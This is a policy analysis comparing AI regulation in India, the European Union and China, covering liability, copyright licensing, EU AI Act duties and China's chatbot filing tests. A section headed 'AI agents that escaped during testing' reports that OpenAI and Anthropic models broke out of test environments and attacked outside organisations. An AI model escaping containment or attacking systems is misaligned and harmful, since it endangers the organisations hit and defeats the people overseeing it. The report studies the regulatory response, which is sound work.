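Existing law often leaves victims to pursue remedies largely on their own. On 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to impropriety over an ethanol programme. The court also asked why platforms lacked effective ways to deal with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court, Nadkarni reports.

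The problem is worse when the harm leaves no public trace, as with the job applicant who does not know that software rejected her. A statute could require the company to tell her, give her its main reasons and let a person review the decision. It could also let her claim compensation through an inexpensive tribunal. The 2023 slides included a right against automated decisions, but neither the Guidelines nor the February rules created one.

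Parliament could also settle who is liable in the shopkeeper's case. It could make the company that runs a chatbot liable for a false accusation, and let that company recover the damages from the model's developer if the fault lay in the model. The shopkeeper would then know whom to sue, and the two companies could divide the cost in their contract. A court might eventually reach the same result, but only after someone had paid for years of litigation.

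The DPDP Act will leave another gap. When its main duties take effect, it will repeal section 43A of the IT Act, which currently lets people claim compensation for negligent data security. Someone whose medical records leak from an AI service will then have better-defined rights over her data but will no longer be able to claim compensation under that section.

New rights would achieve little without someone to enforce them. India's courts are slow, and a tribunal would need staff who could understand a company's technical evidence. The design of the remedy therefore matters at least as much as its existence, but Vaishnaw does not discuss it in his published remarks.

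### Duties for developers

The Reserve Bank's work shows the value and the limit of sector regulation. It told banks to submit board-approved assessments of their vulnerability to frontier-AI cyber risks by 30 June 2026. On 24 June it published draft guidance that would require lenders to manage the risks of models they buy from outside suppliers, Nadkarni reports. A bank that follows both will be better protected. But the Reserve Bank regulates banks, so it cannot make a developer disclose what its model can do or test the model before release.

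Without a duty on developers, each bank has to question the same few companies separately. A large bank may get answers because its contract is valuable, but a small rural lender probably will not. Hospitals and power companies that use these models face the same difficulty. A statute could require the developer to test a model once, disclose the important results to every business customer and report serious incidents to a public body.

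This is the best argument for a law about AI itself, since the 2025 approach has no good substitute for one. The IT Act does not deal with models, and contracts depend on bargaining power. The EU AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, but IANS reports that India does not intend to copy it.

A new law would have to define which developers it covers. A rule for every developer would burden a student who adapts a small model for a regional language, and a rule based on computing power would miss models trained with less of it that later become dangerous. Many of the most capable models come from companies with most of their staff and property outside India. Parliament could require these companies to comply as a condition of selling in India, but to enforce this, the government would have to be willing to block a service that many Indians use.

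### Predictability

Some businesses want a law because they already face a confusing mixture of duties. Nadkarni, an executive at the Indian software company Persistent Systems, writes that a central law could bring "structure and clarity" to a growing collection of principles, sector rules and court decisions. Zoho's Vembu asked for regulation in 2023, though mainly because he feared for jobs and public safety.

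The government's answer on safe harbour illustrates the uncertainty. When Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, asked whether chatbots qualify as intermediaries, junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depended on the service. That is accurate, but a start-up cannot use it to price an insurance policy or decide whether to launch.

A statute would settle this question faster than a series of lawsuits, but it would create new uncertainty for a while. The DPDP Act is an unpromising precedent, since most of its duties will take effect almost four years after Parliament passed it. An AI Act on the same timetable would apply to models that did not exist when Parliament debated it. Drafters could reduce this problem by putting stable matters such as liability in the Act and leaving technical tests to standards that a regulator can update.

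### Bills from individual members of Parliament

Members of Parliament have made their own proposals through private members' bills, which any member who is not a minister may introduce. Parliament has not passed such a bill since 1970. These bills mainly show what members want, and sometimes prompt the government to act.

Two bills introduced in December 2025 dealt directly with AI. Bharti Pardhi, of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, proposed an ethics committee for AI, bias audits, disclosure duties for developers and fines of up to 50 million rupees. Shrikant Shinde, of Shiv Sena, a party in the governing coalition, proposed requiring people to get someone's consent before making a deepfake of them. The demand for an AI law therefore does not come only from the government's opponents.

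Three more bills, all about children online, followed in the parliamentary session of July and August 2026. Baijayant Panda's bill would require children under 13 to get a parent's permission before opening a social media or gaming account. Kartikeya Sharma's would set protective defaults for young users and restrict their access at night. Tewari's would require platforms to anticipate risks to children and design their services to reduce them. Nadkarni does not expect Parliament to take up any of the three.

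Tewari's approach could be the most useful for generative AI. A lonely 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night may come to harm even if the chatbot never says anything unlawful, so a rule about removing content would not help her. A duty to design for foreseeable risks could require the company to recognise signs of distress or limit how strongly the product encourages her to keep talking. If Vaishnaw's concern about psychological harm leads to a legal duty, it will probably have to be a design duty like this.

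### The case for keeping the 2025 approach

Opponents of a new statute can quote the government's own arguments of 2025, but their best evidence is how well some institutions have adapted since. The Supreme Court needed no AI Act when, on 2 July 2026, it set aside decisions by two company law tribunals that had relied on court rulings invented by AI, and told the Bar Council to set up a committee on disciplinary rules for lawyers who cite such rulings.

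Some problems are also technical. In January 2026 Vaishnaw called for deepfake detectors accurate enough to withstand scrutiny in court, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026). An act of Parliament requiring platforms to use detectors would not make the detectors more accurate.

India may also lack the people to enforce a demanding law. According to the parliamentary committee's report, the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees. Only about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 percent, is for "Safe & Trusted AI". Testing frontier models requires expensive computers and researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. A regulator without them would have to rely on documents that companies wrote about themselves, which the largest companies could produce most easily.

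These points are arguments against rushing through a broad statute, but not against clearer liability rules, which courts would apply without needing a new testing laboratory. Ravindran's committee itself recommended that the government clarify liability and amend the IT Act. The government could also raise safety's share of the budget above 0.2 percent when it announces a safety law.

Deepfakes are a poor reason for a new Act. Fraud, forgery and defamation laws already cover the people who make them, and the IT Rules require platforms to label and remove them. The remaining problems are detection, policing and excessive removal. A second set of duties would do little to improve detection or policing, and could make excessive removal worse. If the consultation paper concentrates on deepfakes, it will focus on the area where India least needs a new law.

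### Paying for training data

Copyright is a separate legislative project with its own timetable, handled by the commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). In 2025, DPIIT formed a committee on generative AI that included officials from DPIIT and MeitY. The first part of the committee's working paper, published in December 2025, addressed whether developers may train models on copyrighted books, articles, music and films, and on what terms, according to Mondaq's *TechTicker Issue 73* (2026).

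The committee concluded that existing exceptions for "fair dealing", which allow uses such as private study and criticism, were insufficient to cover AI training. It also thought voluntary licences impractical on a large scale, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). A developer may use millions of works and cannot find and bargain with every owner, so it would make deals with a few large publishers and ignore everyone else.

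The committee therefore proposed a compulsory licence, which would work as follows:

1. A developer could train on any work to which it had lawful access, without asking the owner.
2. The owner could not refuse.
3. Once the developer earned money from the model, it would pay a share of its revenue to a central collecting body made up of rights holders' organisations.
4. A committee appointed by the government would set the rate, and courts could review it.
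5. The collecting body would distribute the money to rights holders.

The plan has a precedent in Indian law. Since 2012 the Copyright Act has let radio and television broadcasters use published music without the owner's consent, as long as they pay a rate that a public body sets. A compulsory licence also has advantages for individual creators and small AI companies. A Marathi novelist with no lawyer would have a claim to some payment, and a start-up could train on the same works as Google without negotiating for them. Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw raised the question of fair compensation for creators at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

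Rights holders object that they would lose the power to refuse. Money may not satisfy a singer who does not want a model to learn her voice, or a newspaper whose readers now get their news from a chatbot. The sums could also be small. If the rate were 1 percent and a company earned 10 billion rupees from its model, the collecting body would have 100 million rupees to divide among newspapers, authors, musicians and film-makers. It would struggle to divide it fairly, because nobody can yet reliably measure how much one novel contributed to a model's performance.

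Developers dislike the plan for other reasons. A charge on revenue applies even to a company that is losing money, and it does not fall if Indian works were only a small part of the training data. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, dissented from the committee's proposal and preferred to let developers train on lawfully available works unless the owner opts out. But an opt-out would be of little use to creators whose works developers had already copied, or who did not know how to opt out.

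The government first allowed 30 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). On 24 July the Delhi High Court weakened one of the committee's premises when it refused interim relief to the news agency ANI, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its reports. The court found, at this preliminary stage, that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of the reports for training. It also found that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT substantially reproduced them, Nadkarni reports.

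If that view survives the full trial, developers will not need a licence under existing law, and Parliament would have to take away that freedom to make them pay. If the court reverses itself, developers will need permission from every copyright owner, which they cannot realistically get. Either result gives one side a strong reason to ask for an amendment to the Copyright Act. The ruling also affects bargaining in the meantime, because OpenAI has less reason to accept a compulsory payment while it is winning.

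The committee left several questions for a second paper, including whether anyone owns the copyright in AI-generated work and who is liable when a model's output infringes someone else's copyright. An illustrator who uses an image generator may therefore be unable to tell a client whether she owns the picture she is selling. Committee members told Hindustan Times that the second paper was due within two months of the first, but it was still unwritten in October 2026.

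## Checks before release or remedies after harm in India and the European Union

India's promised law will have to specify when an AI developer's duties begin. The Guidelines currently make testing and documentation voluntary, and anyone harmed by the product can complain or sue afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires some of this work before release. But the EU has postponed the Act's most detailed duties, so it has not yet tried much of the approach Indian officials say they do not want to copy.

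### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* lists social scoring and "nudifier" apps among the uses the Act bans. Recruitment and lending are high-risk. Chatbots are limited-risk, and their providers mainly have to disclose the use of AI. Spam filters are minimal-risk, and the Act imposes no duties on their providers.

In the earlier example, a job applicant did not know that software had rejected her. Once the high-risk duties apply, the developer of recruitment software will have to manage the risk of bias, check its data, document the system, design it so that a person can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The developer will usually assess its own compliance. Of the high-risk uses that the Act lists by name, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. Under India's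 advisory of March 2024, by contrast, companies would have waited for an official's permission.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other companies' products. Apart from some exemptions for open-source models, every developer must keep technical documentation, give information about its model to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

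The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those whose reach or capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer must evaluate such a model and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model against theft and tampering, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

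The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, according to *GPAI models*, an online compliance guide. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the word fragments, or tokens, in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. The two resulting models might be equally dangerous, so the Act lets a developer contest the presumption and lets the Commission add models below the threshold.

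The transparency rules apply to models of any size. Chatbot users must be told that they are not talking to a human, deepfakes must have a visible or audible label, and generated content, including text, must have marks that software can read.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the model rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for banned practices is 7 percent or €35 million.

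### What the EU began enforcing in 2026 and what it postponed

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish developers for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has had three main powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists in order of severity. The office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

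The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act the same summer, moving the high-risk deadlines and adding two bans. The table shows the current timetable.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | Unchanged |
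| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026 for all |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and lending | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

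The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The delays show that a legislature can pass duties years before it has the institutions to apply them, and India has fewer such institutions than the EU. They do not show that the duties are unworkable.

The amended Act also lets companies avoid the high-risk duties for recruitment tools they put on the EU market before December 2027, as long as they do not significantly change the design. This gap closes only for tools intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

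### India's duties beside Europe's

| Duty | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Compulsory for general-purpose models | Voluntary |
| Testing before release | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, without undue delay | Cyber incidents within six hours; an AI incident database proposed in the Guidelines |
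| Labels | Deepfakes, with machine-readable marks on generated content, including text | Realistic images, video and audio, but not text |
| Regulator | AI Office and national authorities | MeitY for intermediaries, sector regulators for their own fields, none for models |
| Main penalty | Fines based on turnover | Loss of safe harbour |

The largest difference is in the first two rows. A developer can release a frontier model in India without testing or documenting it and break no rule about AI models. India also has no general rule that a chatbot must tell people it is a machine.

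India is stricter than the European Union about some events after release. Since 2022, CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, has required companies to report many kinds of cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Platforms in India must also screen uploads and meet short removal deadlines. India bans deceptive depictions of real people even when they are labelled, while the EU's AI Act usually allows labelled deepfakes.

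The EU's new ban on sexual images covers some developers that India's rules may not. For example, a developer selling a stand-alone image generator that readily undresses people in photographs may not count as an intermediary in India. The EU ban applies to the developer if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces these images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and filtering the output. Developers therefore have to consider misuse before selling a product, even if they never host the images.

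### Harms that compensation cannot repair

The case for acting before release is that some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies during the shutdown, a later court judgment cannot reverse the death. Release itself can also be irreversible, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

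Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cause more damage than the company could pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of 10 billion rupees, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 1 trillion rupees of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion rupees, so removing the risk is worth up to that amount to society. But the developer can lose only its 10 billion, so its own expected loss is 10 million rupees, a hundredth as much. If it considers only its own money, it will refuse a safety measure that costs 20 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, but an insurer would want to test the model too.

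This argument is strong for rare catastrophes but weak for common, limited harms. If a chatbot falsely accuses a shopkeeper, it harms one person, and the company could easily pay him. No test could cover every shopkeeper in India, so a clear right to compensation would help him more than a compulsory evaluation.

India does not yet offer a clear right of this kind. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers defective products and poor services, but only for people who paid or agreed to pay, which excludes someone defamed by a chatbot they never used. This is a weakness in India's own approach, because a government that chooses not to check models before release has more reason to make suing easy.

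The EU uses both methods. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI product will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not help the shopkeeper either.

### Compliance costs and delayed launches

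Opponents of advance duties say the costs fall hardest on small firms. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system, a company's formal procedures for meeting the rules, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large manufacturer probably has such procedures already, but a start-up with ten employees probably does not, and setting them up could cost more than its product is worth.

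All these figures are forecasts, and companies will not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027. The best evidence since the forecasts were made is lawmakers' admission in the 2026 amendments that the burden was "heavier than expected", though they gave no total. They also let all small and medium-sized firms use simpler quality management procedures, which previously only the smallest firms could use.

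The cost argument applies much less to frontier models. Training above the EU's threshold costs many millions of dollars, so a company that can afford it can usually afford to test the model. A start-up that builds a farming app on someone else's model has no duty to run those tests and benefits from the documentation that the developer must supply. India could adopt the EU's testing duties for the largest models without adopting its high-risk rules, and most Indian start-ups would pay nothing directly.

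Critics of European regulation also often cite delayed launches. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 because of the same regulator's questions about training on users' posts, and launched a limited version the following March. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed EU competition law.

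Europeans lost months of use to these delays, but none of the three companies was waiting to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025. Two of the cases concerned data protection, so India could see similar delays under the DPDP Act without passing any AI law. Companies also have an interest in blaming a law they dislike when a product is not ready to launch. The delays are good evidence that European digital regulation as a whole slows some products, but they reveal little about how much model testing slows a release.

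### Too few inspectors and ageing rules

Requiring developers to test their models achieves little if nobody can judge the tests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the EU struggles to hire enough experts, India, with its small safety budget, will probably struggle more. This favours imposing a short list of duties on a few developers. It also weakens the case for relying on Indian courts, which have no staff of AI experts.

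Critics also say that the Act fixes its categories too firmly. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), from the Indian think tank ORF, criticises the Act's "rigid categorisations". Ebers (2024) argues that the risk categories are closed, rest on limited empirical evidence and do not weigh risks against benefits. In the published version, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association. That support is a reason to check the argument, but the argument is fairly sound. A system that screens loan applicants counts as high-risk partly because of its field, even if it is more accurate and less biased than the clerk it replaces.

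The Act's history supports the complaint about ageing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after passing the Act, they had to add the ban on nudifier apps. But the Commission proposed the 2026 amendments in November 2025, and they were in force by late July. MeitY turned its draft labelling rules into law in less than four months, but without a vote.

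### AI agents that escaped during testing

The first serious test of the EU's powers concerns models that caused harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by late August the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's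 first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as the Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* explains, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both cases. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. But that article applies to developers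 of models on the market, so the lawyers' argument is stronger if the escaped model was a separate one that the company had not released. Because the Act is built around release, it is poorly suited to dangers that arise earlier.

The episode also provides some evidence for each side. The testing duties had applied for almost a year and did not prevent the break-ins, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Voluntary disclosure informed the public of the break-ins but did not give the regulator enough information to judge why they happened. The second point matters more for India, whose Guidelines rely on voluntary disclosure. An earlier example is consistent with that point. In January 2026, when the EU's training-data duties were binding but the Commission could not fine anyone, several major developers appeared slow to meet them, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short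 of EU transparency rules on training data*.

If the same thing happened to a hospital in Chennai, CERT-In could demand information about the break-in, and the hospital could claim compensation for unauthorised access under the IT Act. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer was responsible for what its agent did. A prosecution would be harder, because the crime requires dishonest or fraudulent intent and the developer had not meant the agent to escape. Even after such an incident, no Indian agency would have a clear power to make the developer test its next model before release.

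### What a comparison of eight jurisdictions can show

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a more systematic way to compare the two approaches. They cover China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, with policies as they stood on 15 August 2026. They collect each place's official laws, strategies and guidance into one portfolio rather than comparing only the best-known laws. They assess each portfolio against detailed criteria, such as whether the policies cover serious risks, protect the people affected and give institutions the means to act. For each criterion, a scorer picks a level from a fixed scale and cites the provision that justifies it. Having a large economy or many AI chips does not raise a score.

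In this comparison, the EU has a clear legal basis for rights and risk controls, but its weakness is implementation, which still depends on unfinished standards and adequately staffed regulators. India combines binding rules on personal data with voluntary guidance on AI and public spending on computing, data and skills, and its weakness is that the AI guidance lacks legal force.

The paper's short account of India omits the labelling rules of February 2026, although its account of China includes the equivalent rules there. A score that left out India's rules would make the country's approach look more voluntary than it is.

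Even a complete score would not show which approach works better, because it measures what policies provide on paper, not their enforcement or results. The EU could earn credit for its high-risk rules 16 months before any recruiter has to follow them. India could lose marks for having no AI statute even if its courts compensated victims quickly. The method is useful for finding missing duties, but a higher score does not prove that a country is safer.

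### Evidence that would settle the question

The AI Office's work could provide the most direct evidence. If its evaluations find dangerous faults that developers had missed or ignored, and the developers fix them before release, the case for compulsory checks becomes much stronger. If after two or three years the office has mostly collected documents describing what companies already did, India would have good reason to spend its money elsewhere.

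Researchers could test the argument that checks before release delay AI services by listing every major model and feature launched since August 2026, with its release dates in India and the EU and the legal reason for any gap. Delays of a few weeks would be worth accepting to prevent even one serious incident. Delays of a year would be a serious objection to the checks if they were caused by the AI Act rather than by data protection or competition law, especially if they affected medical and educational services.

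India would also need to find out whether its remedies work. Researchers could follow several hundred people harmed by AI and record how many complained, how many received compensation and how long payment took. If most received nothing, the government would have little basis for treating remedies after harm as an alternative to prevention.

Comparing the number of accidents in India and the EU would be much less informative. Companies often release the same model in both, so tests that the EU requires may protect Indians too. The worst accidents are also rare, so several years without one would be weak evidence that either system prevents them. For these risks, the choice between the two systems will have to rest partly on tests of what models can do, because accident statistics would be available only after the harm had occurred.

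## State control over models and their output in India and China

The EU's pre-release checks on the largest AI models mainly cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. China's also cover what a model says about politics, and companies there need the authorities' acceptance before offering a chatbot to the public. India dropped its own demand for permission in March 2024, but its officials have since gained more power to have content removed, and critics say the country is moving towards China's model.

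### How a chatbot reaches the public in China

China has no general AI law, although its state planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Like India's IT Rules, they were issued by the executive without a vote of the legislature.

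China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. They hold providers responsible "as the producers of online information content", according to the English translation in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. China thus made companies responsible for their chatbots' answers within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while Indian law still leaves open whether such an answer counts as the company's own content or a third party's.

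A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also complete a security assessment and a filing before launch. Almost any chatbot open to the public fits this description, because people can ask it about the news. The phrase comes from older internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the same filing duty through China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2023 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media.

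The process has five steps:

1. The company tests its training data, its model's answers and its model's refusals, or pays an outside body to do so.
2. It writes an assessment report, which its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign.
3. It submits the report and other documents to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews them and passes them to the national office.
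4. The national office accepts the filing and publishes the service's name and number.
5. The company launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

A company that builds an app on another company's filed model follows a shorter process and registers with the local office. The underlying model must be filed, so a Chinese start-up cannot lawfully build a public chatbot on an unfiled American model.

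In practice, "filing" works as a licence, although the word sounds like just notifying the government. This is because a company has to wait for its number, and officials can send the documents back or not reply.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Companies therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

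These numbers are evidence against the common prediction that a licensing system would stop a domestic AI industry from growing. But they exclude applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned, and they cannot show what companies removed from their models to get approval.

The register also covers only part of the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of unlawful information, according to Merits & Tree. The number of products was more than six times the number of services and apps on the two registers. Some may have been small tools that needed no filing, but given how many there were, many others probably skipped filing or broke the rules afterwards.

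### The tests and their pass marks

The interim measures do not specify how to assess a model. In February 2024, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards did so in a technical document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

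| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent free of the listed risks | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of all the data | 98 percent free of the listed risks | 2 percent |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused | 15 |
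| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused | 15 |

Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the company must also sample it, and must exclude the whole source if more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". This shapes a model earlier than any filter on its answers can, because a model trained on little material about an event will provide little information about it.

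For the third test, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and draws 1,000 of them at random. It runs the test three times, using people, a keyword list and a classification model in turn to judge the answers. Each time, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of the questions. Because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, allowing one failure in ten is stricter than it sounds. Ordinary users should also see fewer failures, since the document defines a model's output as what it produces before any further processing, and users' questions and answers pass through filters.

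The last test is designed to stop companies from making a chatbot politically safe by having it refuse every question about China. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, which gives the state more influence over what people learn from it than if it refused to discuss them.

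Unlike the companies that MeitY addressed in March 2024, a Chinese developer can run the tests itself and know roughly whether its model would pass. Although the tests use clear numbers, the categories they cover are still vague. "Harms the image of the state" is no more precise than "unreliable", and a developer that misinterprets a category has no independent body to ask.

The tests are also weak on the dangers that most worry frontier developers. Under the 2024 document, companies should pay close attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The question bank's list of 31 risks doesn't mention these abilities, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at hacking.

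China has since adopted a national standard on the same subject, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The new standard gives more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often replace their models.

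### Labels and AI companions

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, nearly six months before India's. They cover text as well as images, audio and video. The company that generates the content adds a label people can notice and metadata naming the service. Platforms then read the metadata of each upload. They mark content as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if there is no such metadata or user declaration but the platform's software finds traces of AI.

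China's three labels reflect how often detectors err better than India's single label does. China's rules are also more flexible because they let a user ask for a file without the visible label, an exception India's rules lack. The company must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling the file, and then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

The newest Chinese rules cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and the final version followed on 10 April 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that the rules have been in force since 15 July.

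China's draft rules on human-like AI services, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered any service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final text applies only if the emotional interaction is continuing, and it exempts customer service, work assistants, education and research that do not involve such interaction.

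The rules combine political control with consumer protection. The same list bans the usual political content and encouraging suicide, manipulating users into bad decisions and flattering them until they become dependent. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, sets out the practical duties. A provider may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and needs a parent's consent to offer other companion services to a child under 14. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave without pleading with them to stay. If a user clearly shows an intention to harm themselves, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

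A provider must assess the service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done these assessments. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A successful company would lose far more if it were ordered to stop offering the service.

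Vaishnaw has named psychological harm as a reason for an Indian law, and several of these duties would help the lonely 14-year-old in the earlier example. None of them depends on censorship, so India could adopt the ban on virtual partners for children or the two-hour reminder without taking anything else from China. The duty to detect a crisis is harder to copy safely, because a company can only notice that a user is desperate by monitoring intimate conversations, and India's data protection duties do not begin until May 2027.

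### Who decides in each country

India and China differ most clearly over the release of AI services. An Indian developer can offer a chatbot to the public without getting approval or passing a test. MeitY can still pressure a company, as it did when it asked WhatsApp to postpone usernames, but a company that refuses breaks no rule about releases. In China, a company that refused would be operating without a filing, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service. Under the interim measures, they can also have a foreign service blocked.

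The two countries also differ in who decides what is forbidden. Chinese ministries list the prohibited content, and companies have to build those prohibitions into their models. India's Constitution lets the state restrict speech only on certain grounds, such as public order, defamation and the security of the state. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court used those limits to strike down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages. China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech, but no Chinese court can strike down a national law for violating it.

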